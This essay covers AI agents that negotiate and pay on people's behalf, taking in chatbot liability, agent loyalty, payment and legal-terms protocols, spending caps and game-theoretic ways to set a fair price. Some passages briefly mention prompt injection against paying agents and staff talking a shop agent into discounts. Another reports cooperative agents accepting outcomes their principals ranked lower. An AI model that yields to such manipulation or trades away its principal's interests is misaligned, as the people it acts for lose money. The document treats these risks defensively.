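The best-known ruling on a chatbot's promise came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia in 2024. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt looked up flights on Air Canada's website. Its chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, but the airline's policy did not allow this. CBS News reported that he claimed C$880, which he understood to be the difference in fares.

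Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", according to the Canadian law firm Lerners. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote in a passage quoted by Gizmodo that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

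The ruling was based on negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that harms them when they rely on it. It did not decide whether the chatbot had authority to make a deal. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that apparent authority also applies to such cases, because a company gives its chatbot a branded interface and an official customer-service role, so customers have little reason to check what it tells them.

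The legal basis of a claim affects how much someone can recover. Suppose the workshop's chatbot promises Ben €70 for a double booking, although the workshop's rules allow only €40. If he sues for misrepresentation, he has to show that relying on the promise caused him a loss, perhaps because he turned down another slot. If he accepted the €70 in settlement of his complaint and the chatbot had apparent authority, he can claim the agreed €70. *Moffatt* gives limited guidance on such questions. Hedley (2024), in a mailing-list post titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision and thought its analysis rather superficial.

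In March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published guidance that covers AI agents that talk to customers or process refunds. Under *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for what its agent does just as it is for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The CMA warns of fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026) explains that the CMA also expects regular human oversight and quick corrections, especially where an agent deals with many people or with vulnerable customers.

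Agents now also close deals, not just answer questions. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators to reach binding agreements with suppliers. Air Canada's chatbot could only make a promise, and the airline kept the money until it lost the case. An agent with a payment tool can send the money before anyone notices the mistake, then repeat it with the next customer. Consumer Finance Monitor predicts class actions over errors that agents repeat across thousands or millions of transactions.

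### Acting for both sides

A human agent's duty of loyalty to its principal covers everything connected with the job. The Restatement also forbids an agent to deal with its principal on behalf of an adverse party. Ana's representative therefore should not also bargain for Ben unless Ana and Ben both agree.

That agreement counts only if the agent has acted in good faith and disclosed the facts that would reasonably affect each person's judgment. A shared agent would therefore have to tell Ben about Ana's €90 limit and Ana about Ben's €60 minimum, since each figure would certainly affect the other person's judgment. The principals can solve this by agreeing in advance not to hear each other's limits. A deployer could ask them this way: "One agent will act for both of you. It will know both limits, reveal neither, and propose a price by the rule below."

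The same company may instead run two agents, one for Ana and one for Ben. Each can be loyal to its own principal only if neither can read the other's files. Ana and Ben should still know that one company runs both agents, because the company could favour whichever of them pays it more.

The rules for lawyers are the most developed model for handling the decision to settle. Under Rule 1.2 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, a lawyer must follow the client's decision on whether to settle. The client can authorise a particular step in advance and can withdraw that authority at any time. Ana's €70 mandate likewise lets her agent accept €65 without calling her, and she must be able to cancel it until there is a deal.

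Rule 1.8(g) covers a lawyer who settles the claims of several clients together. Each client must give informed consent in a signed document, after learning about all the claims and each person's part in the settlement. Suppose five members lose their slots because a machine breaks, and their shared agent negotiates €200 from the manufacturer, planning to give Ben €80 and the others €30 each. Under a rule like 1.8(g), all five would have to see that division before agreeing. Otherwise the agent could win over the most stubborn member with money that should have gone to the rest.

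In 2006, New Jersey's highest court held that clients cannot satisfy this rule by promising in advance to accept whatever the majority decides. Members of a common fund can reasonably vote on how it spends their contributions, but a vote should not settle Ben's own claim against the manufacturer unless he agrees to the actual terms.

Mediators have no client to be loyal to and must remain impartial. Under the 2005 standards for mediators, they also should not accept a fee that depends on the result or the size of the settlement. A deployer that takes 5% of every side payment would break that rule, because its mediator would earn more by proposing €85 than €65. A flat fee, due whether or not the parties agree, removes that incentive. A mediating agent should normally stay at the first two levels, where it can suggest a payment or carry an offer but cannot spend anyone's money.

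### A written compensation policy

Deployers that let an agent spend the deployer's money need rules specific enough for software to apply. τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents from the software company Sierra, contains a good example. It gives an AI agent a simulated airline's policy and booking database, and another AI model plays the customer.

The airline pays compensation in travel certificates. Passengers qualify if they have silver or gold membership, have travel insurance or fly business class.

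| Situation | Certificate | What the agent must do first |
|---|---|---|
| A qualifying customer complains about a cancelled flight | $100 per passenger | Confirm the facts |
| A qualifying customer complains about a delayed flight and wants to change or cancel the booking | $50 per passenger | Confirm the facts and make the change or cancellation |
| A regular member without insurance flies economy or basic economy | Nothing | – |

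The agent may not offer a certificate until the customer complains and explicitly asks for compensation. A gold member travelling with two other people on a cancelled flight can get $300 if she does both, but gets nothing if she only complains.

This policy works well as a limit on authority. The agent can check the flight, membership and number of passengers in the database, and a passenger can't raise the sum by telling a sad story. The certificate is less convincing as compensation, because its value does not depend on what the passenger lost, and the airline's policy more accurately calls it a gesture. Someone who missed a wedding gets the same $100 as someone who reached home an hour late, and an economy passenger with no insurance gets nothing in either case.

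In τ-bench, the software that issues certificates accepts any amount the agent enters, so only the model's reading of the policy stops it from sending $3,000 instead of $300. That makes sense in a test of whether models follow rules. In a real service, the deployer should have the payment software look up the facts and calculate the amount, leaving the model to explain the result to the customer.

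### How a payment system encodes a mandate

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as an open standard for payments by AI agents. Development has since moved to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. The protocol turns a mandate into signed digital files that other companies' software can check.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* separates a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, from a Payment Mandate, which covers how it may pay. Each can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase that the agent has yet to find, and a closed one authorises a specific purchase. When the user wants the agent to buy something in their absence, the process works like this:

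1. The user describes the task, and the agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model, shows the user these limits. The user confirms them, for instance with a fingerprint, and the screen signs both mandates. The signed files name the agent's cryptographic key, so no other agent can use them.
3. The user leaves. The agent finds a suitable item, and the merchant sends it a signed checkout with the details and price.
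4. The agent writes closed mandates for that purchase and signs them with its own key. Each contains a hash, a short code calculated from another file that no longer matches if someone alters that file. The hashes tie the closed mandates to the user's limits and to the merchant's checkout.
5. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the Payment Mandates against the limits and releases a token, a credential for this one purchase.
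6. The merchant checks that the item is within the limits, and its payment processor checks the token. Both return signed receipts.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a sample purchase of limited-edition trainers. The user permits one pair from one shop for up to $200, and the permission expires after an hour. The agent buys them for $199. Other limits can cover the total budget, how often the agent may pay and on which dates. If the merchant or the payment company finds that a limit is unresolved, it can return an error and bring the user back to approve the purchase directly.

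All the checks run in ordinary code, even when a company uses a language model for the rest of its work. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model reads, so they treat every AI agent as a potential attacker. A malicious message might persuade Ana's agent to waste €70, but the payment company would reject a payment of €700.

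AP2 also forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one, which prevents it from using one permission for several purchases. That would stop Ana's agent from paying three people for one Friday, but not from promising to pay them. The cap applies to payments, and Ben may have a claim if the agent offers him €85 and the payment then fails. A deployer should run every message that contains a price through the same check before it goes out.

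The protocol does not yet suit Ana and Ben well, because it is designed for payments to a merchant who issues a signed checkout. A payment service could act as the merchant. It would list the transfer of Ben's Friday at €70, collect the money from Ana and pay Ben once the calendar shows the change. The service would have to get Ben's consent separately, since AP2's mandates record only the buyer's.

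Ana's limit also needs protection. It is in the open Payment Mandate, which goes to the payment companies and not to the merchant as such. But AP2 lets a merchant process its own payments, and a merchant that does so could see that she was willing to pay more. The company that processes her payment should therefore have no part in advising Ben.

In a dispute, the mandates and receipts show what the user approved and what each company received. These records could help with chargebacks, in which a cardholder's bank reverses a payment. A merchant who cannot prove that the cardholder authorised an AI agent's purchase may lose the money, and Davis Wright Tremaine expects merchants to block purchases by agents if no accepted form of proof exists. AP2 supplies evidence but leaves the process for resolving disputes to others.

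### What the Legal Context Protocol adds

American law already allows software to form contracts. Forty-nine states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that purchases by an AI agent can be valid under it. A contract can exist even if no person reviewed what the agents did. But Ben would struggle to enforce a contract if he could not prove its terms.

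The Legal Context Protocol (LCP) addresses that problem. The American Arbitration Association, which administers arbitration and mediation, launched it in June 2026 with the technology company Integra Ledger. Google is among the founding contributors. The association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* explains that payment systems show what someone paid and identity systems show who acted, but neither supplies the terms of the deal or the law that governs it.

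Before an agent commits to a deal, it retrieves the terms and checks them against a hash of the document. The payment record then stores the hash, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. If they later disagree, either side can hash its copy and see whether the result matches the one in the record. The terms can also name the governing law and a way to resolve disputes.

The draft standard, Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, requires a company only to put one file, with a link to its terms, at a fixed address on its website. Everything else is optional, including the fingerprint. On the Legal Context Protocol site, the draft's supporters describe four levels of trust, from just publishing the terms to connecting them with outside legal services. *Level 4* includes escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have done their part.

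For the Friday slot, AP2 could prove that Ana authorised a payment of up to €70. LCP could prove that the terms promised her a refund if the workshop closed that day. Neither would show that Ben understood the deal or that Ana's agent told him the truth. The American Arbitration Association says that LCP does not make an agreement enforceable, and an unaltered copy of the terms does not give the agent authority it lacked.

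A fingerprint is probably enough for a €70 trade. Separate signatures and escrow make more sense when a tenant gives up a lease for €5,000, because either side could lose enough to justify the extra time.

### Anthropic's consultations with law firms

In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how AI agents should negotiate for people. According to Colliander's *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026), two people familiar with the company's thinking told the newspaper that Anthropic wanted to learn how lawyers advance a client's case while respecting a reasonable outcome. The work covers haggling over goods, customer service disputes and pay negotiations. *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of the same report, describes the aim as "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other.

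Anthropic has considered asking users to sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. It is also weighing how often an agent should consult its principal during a negotiation and how suspicious it should be of other agents. Anthropic declined to comment, so the report does not show what the company will decide on these questions.

In September 2026, 201 Anthropic employees swapped books through Claude agents, and the company's report on the experiment compared these agents with human brokers. American stockbrokers must look for the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggested that AI agents may need similar certification, plus a test of whether the agent has understood its client.

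The experiment also raised a question of loyalty. The researchers told half of the agents to bargain ruthlessly and the other half to help everyone get a book they liked. Some of the cooperative agents accepted books that their principals ranked lower so that nobody would go without. This did little harm in an office book swap, but Ana might object if her agent paid Ben an extra €10 just to help him. If she wants it to be generous, her mandate should include a sum for that purpose.

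### How narrow the cap should be

A low cap limits what a mistake can cost, but it also blocks some good deals. Suppose Ana wants one Friday a month for the next five months, and each is worth €90 to her. The five holders would accept minimums of €30, €45, €60, €75 and €85. In the table, her agent makes a deal whenever the holder's minimum is within the agent's cap.

| Cap | Deals | Combined gain for Ana and the holders | Most she can lose on one bad payment |
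|---|---|---|---|
| €50 | 2 | €105 | €50 |
| €70 | 3 | €135 | €70 |
| €90 | 5 | €155 | €90 |

Lowering the cap from €90 to €70 loses two of the five deals but only €20 of the €155 gain. The lower cap blocks the most expensive sellers, and trades with them create the least value.

Ana can recover some of that €20 by approving higher prices herself. Suppose each request takes attention worth €2 to her, and one seller in five gives up before she replies. The two expensive deals together then gain her €12 on average, after subtracting the value of her attention, which is €8 less than if the agent decided alone.

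She can weigh this €8 against the risk that the agent pays its full cap and gets nothing in return. Each time that happens, a €90 cap costs her €20 more than a €70 cap. Over five trades, the higher cap is worthwhile only if this happens in less than 8% of trades. She should lower that threshold if she expects the agent to bargain less carefully when it has more money available.

A deployer could lose money through all its agents at once, because one trick may work on every one of them. In Project Vend, Anthropic staff talked an agent running a small shop into giving discounts, and anyone who finds a reliable way to do this can use it repeatedly. If a trick works once on each of a thousand agents, raising the cap per payment by €20 could cost the deployer an extra €20,000 in an afternoon. A daily limit on the total that all agents can pay protects against this and blocks hardly any deals on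 an ordinary day.

Delay matters more when the opportunity is short-lived. If Ben offers his slot an hour before it starts, a request that waits in Ana's inbox until the evening has the same effect as a refusal. She could allow a higher cap for same-day deals, or name someone else who can approve them. Someone who receives twenty requests a week may also start approving them without reading them, so the cap should be high enough that the agent rarely needs to ask.

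### A mandate for the Friday slot

Ana could give her representative the following mandate. It puts the agent at the third level and lets it offer up to €70 on its own, or up to €90 with her approval.

| Item | Ana's mandate |
|---|---|
| Principal and agent | Ana; her representative, which acts for nobody else in this deal |
| Task | Obtain Ben's workshop slot this Friday |
| Who may receive money | Ben only; nothing to the office manager or to the company behind Ben's assistant |
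| Cap | €70 in total, including fees, from Ana's card |
| Approval | Ana must approve any sum from €70.01 to €90; without a reply, the agent makes no higher offer |
| Other promises | None; the agent may not offer Ana's other bookings or any favours |
| Open offers | One at a time |
| Messages | One offer and one reminder, plus replies to Ben's questions |
| Ana's limits | The agent declines to discuss them and never describes €70 as her maximum |
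| Ben's private information | The agent may not look for it or use it to set the price |
| When the offer binds Ana | When Ben accepts and the payment service confirms the terms |
| When Ben gets the money | When the workshop's calendar shows the slot in Ana's name |
| Expiry and cancellation | Wednesday at 6 p.m.; Ana can cancel earlier if there is no binding deal |
| Undoing the deal | The payment service refunds Ana if the slot has not moved by Thursday noon or the workshop closes on Friday |
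| Records | Ana sees everything; Ben sees the offers, terms and receipt; the workshop sees only the change of booking |
| Responsibility | Ana pays for deals within the mandate; the deployer covers any payment its agent makes outside it |

Suppose the agent offers €65 and Ben asks for €75. The agent tells him it needs to check, and sends Ana his price, the time left and a reminder that Friday is worth €90 to her. If she approves, the trusted screen signs a new limit of €75 for this deal only. If she is in a meeting until Wednesday evening, the mandate expires, Ben keeps his Friday, and they miss a trade that would have made them €30 better off together.

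## Setting the amount when the parties' interests are known

Ana's mandate sets the most her agent may pay but doesn't specify which price between €60 and €90 to propose. The simplest answers in game theory are for cases where everyone knows what Friday is worth to Ana and to Ben (if either might misstate it, the agent needs other rules) and where utility is transferable, meaning a euro is worth the same to whoever has it. Paying €70 then moves €70 of value from Ana to Ben and changes nothing else.

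### Nash's equal split

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash looked for the bargain that two rational people should reach. He measured their gains from the disagreement point, which is what each gets if bargaining fails. He required that no other available bargain be better for both, and that two people in identical positions gain equally. The choice also should not change if an option they would not have chosen is removed, or if either person's utility is measured in different units. Nash proved that the only rule that meets these conditions is to choose the bargain with the largest product of the two gains.

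If Ben has the booking and the talks fail, Ana gets nothing and Ben keeps a slot worth €60. At a price *p*, Ana gains 90 − *p* and Ben gains *p* − 60. The product of their gains is 20 × 10 = 200 at €70 and reaches its maximum of 15 × 15 = 225 at €75. The gains always add up to €30, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. Nash therefore concluded that when people can pay each other, each should get "the same money profit".

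Philosophers and economists have proposed several rivals to Nash's rule, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) concludes that none is clearly best. The choice matters much less when money is available, because all the major solutions then recommend an equal split of the gain over a given disagreement point (Kalai and Kalai, *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, 2011).

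Nash assumed that the two people bargain equally well and know each other's preferences. So a mediator could defend €75 as a fair price, but Ana's agent might get a different amount by haggling.

### How the entitlement fixes the payment

The equal split can produce very different payments for the same slot. If Ana would get *a* and Ben would get *b* without a deal, she should pay him (90 + *b* − *a*) / 2. The table applies this formula to four rules for what happens if they don't agree.

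| If the talks fail | Ana gets | Ben gets | Ana pays Ben | Each gains from the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben keeps the slot | €0 | €60 | €75 | €15 |
| A coin flip decides | €45 | €30 | €37.50 | €7.50 |
| Nobody gets the slot | €0 | €0 | €45 | €45 |
| Ana keeps the slot | €90 | €0 | €0 | €0 |

Ana uses the workshop in every row, as Coase's argument predicts, but the payment changes from nothing to €75 depending on who is entitled to the workshop. A €10 error in Ana's valuation changes the payment by €5, while an error about who has the booking changes it by €75.

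If Ben had a booking, a manager who threatens to lock the workshop unless the two members agree takes that booking away from him. He ends up with €45, as the third row shows, which is less than the slot was worth to him before the manager intervened. Mediators can miss this because the threat may seem even-handed, as neither member gets anything if they fail to agree.

The disagreement point also depends on each person's other options. If a free Monday lowered Ben's minimum to €15, the equal split would fall to €52.50. If Ana could rent a bench elsewhere and come out €20 ahead, she would pay at most €70 for Ben's slot and the split would be €65. An agent needs to check that such options exist, because a person who exaggerates undetected gains €5 for every €10 of exaggeration.

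### The coco value

In the example so far, a failed negotiation leaves Ana and Ben with whatever the rules give them. In many conflicts, people can also choose what to do after talks fail, and some choices hurt the other side. Kalai and Kalai's method for such two-person conflicts produces the coco value, short for "cooperative-competitive".

In their example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second earns $1. If they choose the same place, they split its customers equally. Each cell shows the first vendor's profit, then the second's.

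| | Second vendor at the airport | Second vendor at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| First vendor at the airport | $120, $40 | $240, $200 |
| First vendor at the beach | $600, $80 | $300, $100 |

Without an agreement, both vendors go to the beach and earn a total of $400. They would earn a total of $680 if the second vendor went to the airport, but he would lose $20 by moving, so the first vendor has to pay him to move. The coco value gives the amount in three steps.

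1. Take the highest possible total, $680, and give each vendor half, or $340.
2. Imagine a contest in which the first vendor tries to make his lead over the second as large as possible, and the second tries to make it small. Both choose the beach, where the lead is $200. Half of that is $100.
3. Add the $100 to the first vendor's share and subtract it from the second's, which gives $440 and $240.

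The first vendor therefore earns $600 at the beach and pays the second $160. Each ends up $140 better off than if both had gone to the beach.

Nobody in this example has to act out of spite, because each vendor would earn the most at the beach anyway. The method works differently when someone can do harm at a cost to themselves. Suppose Ben has the Friday booking, and Ana could run a noisy planer next door. Running it would cost her €10 in electricity and time, and reduce the value of Ben's day by €50. In the imagined contest she runs it, since Ben loses more than she does. The disagreement point becomes −€10 for Ana and €10 for Ben, and the price of his slot falls from €75 to €55, so the threat saves Ana €20 without her actually running the planer.

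### Whether a settlement should reflect threats

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor objects that the coco value encourages people to invent ways of hurting each other. If someone gains an option that costs them nothing to use and that the other person would pay $1,000 to avoid, they receive $500 under the coco value for not using it.

Diffractor traces the problem to one of the conditions from which Kalai and Kalai derive their value, that an additional option must never make a player worse off. They defend this condition by saying that an arbiter should reward people, or at least not punish them, for revealing more options, because this helps the arbiter find the best total. That is a good reason to reward Ana for mentioning a spare bench that Ben could use, but it doesn't justify paying for the planer, which can only reduce the total.

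Another defence is that a settlement must reflect power if it is to last. In *Cooperative strategic games*, Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) study a value for any number of players that includes their ability to threaten one another. It counts the losses a player can inflict, but Kohlberg and Neyman stress that it also counts what "spoilers" lose by inflicting them. Such a figure can help someone decide whether to settle or fight, but a person's power to demand €20 doesn't show that they ought to get it.

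The philosopher John Rawls says that distributing things to people "according to their threat advantage" is not the basis of political justice (quoted in Otsuka 2025, *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*). Rawls was discussing the principles that govern a whole society, so his argument doesn't directly rule out hard bargaining over a workshop.

Threat advantages can also arise without malice. In 1954 the philosopher Richard Braithwaite imagined two musicians, Luke and Matthew, who disturb each other when they play at the same time. Playing at the same time is the worst outcome for Luke but not for Matthew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares three well-known bargaining solutions for this case, and all of them give Matthew the larger share because he can better tolerate a failure to agree. If an agent used one of these methods for Nadia and Tom,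 Tom would do badly because the noise hurts him more.

Diffractor instead proposes starting from what each side would do for its own benefit if the talks really failed, then splitting the gain from there. Ana would lose €10 by running the planer and gain nothing, so she would leave it off, and the price would return to €75. This removes most threats but leaves some ambiguity. For example, when two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, each does better to swerve if the other goes straight, so there are two possible starting points, each favouring a different driver. One commenter adds that when people settle a conflict, nobody observes what would have happened without the settlement.

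*Justice as Optimific Bargaining* answers Rawls's objection more directly by proposing rights as the disagreement point. The two ideas combine well for an agent working under a building's or workshop's rules. The agent can assume that, without an agreement, each person will respect the rules and otherwise do what suits them best. It can ignore any harm they would cause only to improve their bargaining position. Nadia would then get nothing for ending her rehearsals at ten.

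### Three or more people

Suppose Ana needs only one Friday this month. Ben and Farah each have one, and Ben would accept no less than €60 for his, while Farah would accept €30. Ana should buy Farah's, which creates a gain of €60. But Ben's Friday gives Ana an alternative, so it is unclear whether he should get a share of that gain.

The Shapley value sets each person's share by averaging what they contribute. *A Cooperative Game-Theoretic Framework for Real-Time Deviation Settlement in Local Energy Communities* (2026) describes it as if people arrived in random order and each received whatever their arrival added to the group's total. Ana and Ben can create a gain of €30 together, Ana and Farah can create €60, and all three can also create €60. Ben and Farah can create nothing without Ana.

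| Order of arrival | Ana adds | Ben adds | Farah adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Farah | €0 | €30 | €30 |
| Ana, Farah, Ben | €0 | €0 | €60 |
| Ben, Ana, Farah | €30 | €0 | €30 |
| Ben, Farah, Ana | €60 | €0 | €0 |
| Farah, Ana, Ben | €60 | €0 | €0 |
| Farah, Ben, Ana | €60 | €0 | €0 |
| Average | €35 | €5 | €20 |

Ana would pay Farah €50, which covers Farah's €30 minimum and €20 share. Ana would also pay Ben €5, although he keeps his booking.

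This method is appealing because of the conditions it satisfies, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists as efficiency, symmetry and linearity. Here, efficiency means that the shares add up to the whole gain, symmetry means that people in equivalent positions get equal shares, and linearity means that a person's share of two separate deals combined equals the sum of their shares of each.

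But Ana and Farah may refuse to pay Ben. If they ignore him and trade at €52, Ana gains €38 and Farah €22, so both do better than under the Shapley value. More generally, according to the energy paper, the rule ensures that no individual loses by taking part, but a subgroup may do better on its own. The Shapley value therefore suits people who have already agreed to share their gains, such as the members of a common fund. In an open market for bookings, an agent should expect Farah's price to lie between her €30 minimum and the €60 at which Ana could buy from Ben.

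Calculating the shares also takes a lot of information. For fourteen members, an agent would need to know what each of more than 16,000 possible groups could achieve. *Sequential Pricing Mechanisms for Surplus Division* (2026) describes a bidding process that produces the same shares. The players' bids decide who moves first and how much the others pay that person, and in equilibrium everyone gets their Shapley value. No central agent has to calculate the shares, but the players still need to understand the situation well enough to bid correctly.

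Researchers have also combined the Shapley and coco values for groups whose members can hurt one another. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) does this for situations that change as the players act. The objection to rewarding threats applies to these methods too.

### Loss, gain or going rate

An equal split is only one way to set the payment. An agent could also pay Ben just enough to cover his loss, or pay the usual price for a Friday, which might be €68 if similar slots have recently sold for that much.

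| Standard | Payment | What the agent must know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make good the loss | €60 | Ben's value | Ben gains nothing by agreeing |
| Split the gain equally | €75 | Both values | Ben gets more simply because Ana needs the slot more |
| Pay the going rate | €68 | Recent prices | The rate may be too low for Ben or too high for Ana |

These standards can produce very different amounts. A ransom strip is a small piece of land that a developer must cross to reach a building site. In an example from isurv's *Land value*, a strip is worth £100,000 by itself, but access to the site would create a gain of £4.5 million. Many valuers would value the strip at £1.5 million, a third of that gain.

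The one-third share comes from *Stokes v Cambridge Corporation*, a 1961 English case. The British Valuation Office Agency's *Practice Note 2/6* treats an equal split as a reasonable starting point. It explains that the owner in *Stokes* would have taken less because the development would also benefit the owner's other land, and the owner would not have to pay for building the access. Some valuers still apply one-third as a fixed rule. But in *Cooper v Ludgate House*, a 2025 judgment cited by the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the judge said that a negotiation cannot be assumed to end at one-third.

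At a price of €70, Ben gets a third of the €30 gain. By the reasoning in *Stokes*, that split could be fair if Ana's project would also help him, or if she bore all the cost of arranging the swap. Without such a reason, a mediator should start from €75.

When someone cannot refuse, compensation should at least cover their loss. For example, if a deployer's mistake has already deprived Ben of his Friday slot, which was worth €60 to him, the deployer owes him €60 even if the slot was worth only €20 to whoever got it. When Ben is free to refuse, he has no reason to accept exactly €60, so an agent that never offers more will miss good trades.

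The going rate is often the most practical choice for small trades, because the agent doesn't have to ask what anyone can afford. It also stops the agent from charging Ana more because she is desperate. But if the rate were €55, Ben would refuse and the two would lose a €30 gain. An agent could propose the going rate first and move to an equal split only if one of them rejects it.

### Why willingness to pay favours richer people

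All these calculations treat a euro as equally valuable to everyone. Nash accepted this as an approximation for sums small enough that each extra euro matters about as much as the last. The approximation works for Ana and Ben if they have similar incomes, but not for a consultant who earns €60 an hour and a student who earns €10.

Suppose the consultant and the student both want a Friday that nobody has booked. The consultant would work two extra hours in exchange for it, and the student would work eight.

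| | Consultant | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Hours they would work for the slot | 2 | 8 |
| Hourly wage | €60 | €10 |
| Willingness to pay | €120 | €80 |

The consultant would pay more for the workshop slot, but the student would work four times as many hours to get it. Hours are also an imperfect measure, since an hour of work may be harder on one person than the other. Still, the money figures clearly reflect more than how much each person wants to use the workshop.

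This is a serious problem for Kaldor–Hicks efficiency, a test that the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they pay. Suppose the student has booked Friday and a shared agent gives it to the consultant. The consultant gains €120 and the student loses €80, so the change passes the test by €40. But if the consultant pays nothing, the student has lost something worth eight hours of their own work so that the consultant could gain something worth two hours of theirs.

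Defenders of the test argue that people win some decisions and lose others, so the results even out. This is plausible among people with similar incomes, but a poorer person will tend to lose repeatedly, because every decision uses the same biased measure.

Actually paying compensation avoids much of this harm. If the consultant pays €100, the student gets what she earns in ten hours for a slot she would have worked eight hours to get, and the consultant is still €20 better off. An agent should therefore never treat the possibility of compensation as a substitute for paying it. But payment protects the student only if she holds the booking. If the workshop auctions the slot, the consultant wins at about €80, the workshop keeps the money, and the student gets nothing.

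Nash's rule has its own bias when people differ in how much they need money. Suppose Ben is short of cash, so the first few euros he gains matter much more to him than later ones, and his utility is the square root of his gain. Ana's utility is still proportional to hers. The product of their utilities is then largest when Ben gains €10 and Ana gains €20, so the price is €70 instead of €75. Ben gets less because going without a deal would be harder on him. An agent that splits the total gain equally in euros avoids this and doesn't have to investigate anyone's finances.

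### Welfare weights

One remedy is to count a euro for more when it goes to someone who needs it more. In *Inequality and Market Design*, Dworczak defines a person's welfare weight as the social value of giving them a dollar. If a euro counts twice as much for the student as for the consultant, her €80 counts as €160 against his €120, and a shared agent would give her the slot. She would get it at any weight above 1.5 times his.

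Someone has to choose that number, and it is hard to choose well. Income is an imperfect guide because a student with a low income may have rich parents, and a consultant with a high income may support five relatives. Members would also have to reveal their finances to the agent or let it guess, and they would have a reason to appear poorer than they are.

Weights also change how a shared agent treats payments. If the student's weight is two, each euro the consultant pays her raises the weighted total by one instead of leaving it unchanged. An agent that maximises this total would charge him as much as it could, even when she has given up nothing. A deployer that uses weights to decide who gets the slot should therefore set the payment by a separate rule.

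### Equal budgets of points

With Krier's equal allowance of credits, members' incomes would not affect how much they could bid. If every member gets 100 credits a month, and the student bids 60 for the Friday before an exam while the consultant bids 30, the student gets that Friday.

Points show how much someone wants one slot compared with other slots, but not whether they want it more than another person does. Suppose Leo depends on the workshop for his living and needs all four Fridays. He can bid only 25 points for each, so he loses one to a hobbyist who comes once a month and bids 60. Points are also poor compensation for lost wages, because Ben can't pay his rent with them. If members can sell points for cash, the consultant can buy the student's, and income again affects who gets a slot.

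### Changing the prices

Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2021), in *Redistribution Through Markets*, asked how to design a market when nobody can directly observe who needs money most. In their model, buyers and sellers differ in how much they value an object and how much an extra dollar is worth to them. The designer wants to maximize total welfare but must rely on what people choose to buy and sell. Dworczak and colleagues found that a competitive price is not always best, and that the right remedy depends on where the inequality lies.

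If one side of the market is much poorer than the other, the best design charges buyers more than it pays sellers and gives the difference in equal lump sums to everyone on the poorer side. Suppose most people selling Friday slots are students and most buyers are consultants. Buyers might pay €80 and sellers receive €60, with the remaining €20 going into a fund for all the students. Even students whose slots nobody wants would benefit. However, some worthwhile trades would no longer happen. A buyer willing to pay at most €75 and a seller willing to accept at least €65 could not trade, which would lose a gain of €10.

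If the inequality is among people on the same side, it may be best to control the price, even though more people will then want the object than can have it. The workshop could sell a guaranteed Friday for €80 and a half chance of one for €25. The consultant, who values the slot at €120, gains €40 from the guarantee and an average of €35 from the half chance, so he buys the guarantee. The student values it at €80, so she gains nothing from the guarantee but an average of €15 from the half chance. The lottery helps poorer members, but it is wasteful because it will sometimes give a slot to someone who wants it less.

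Rationing makes sense only when inequality is large and willingness to pay reveals who is poor. Dworczak considers a simplified case with only buyers, whose willingness to pay is spread evenly and who share the revenue equally. Selling at a single price is best there if no group of buyers with the same willingness to pay has an average welfare weight above twice the overall average. If half the members are students and a euro counts six times as much for them as for the rest, the students' weight is only about 1.7 times the average, so the workshop should not ration. If only a quarter are students, their weight is about 2.7 times the average, and rationing could be worthwhile if low bids mostly come from students.

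These results concern rules for a whole market, where a designer knows roughly how needs and incomes vary. An agent handling one dispute between two people knows much less, and it can't run a lottery for half of a slot that Ben already owns.

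## Setting the amount when the parties may misstate their interests

Under an equal split, Ana and Ben can each get a better price by misstating their interests, as long as the other is honest. But if Ben claims that he needs at least €80 and Ana claims that Friday is worth only €70 to her, the agent will wrongly conclude that no price suits them both.

Economists who work on mechanism design look for rules that still work when people can lie about what they want. A rule is **incentive compatible** if nobody gains by misstating their interests. The strong version requires this whatever the others say, while the weaker version requires it only on average and when the others are honest. A rule has **budget balance** if the payments among the parties sum to zero, so no outsider adds or takes money. **Voluntary participation** means that nobody expects to be worse off by taking part than by refusing.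 If Ben refuses, he keeps his Friday.

### Why splitting the difference invites lies

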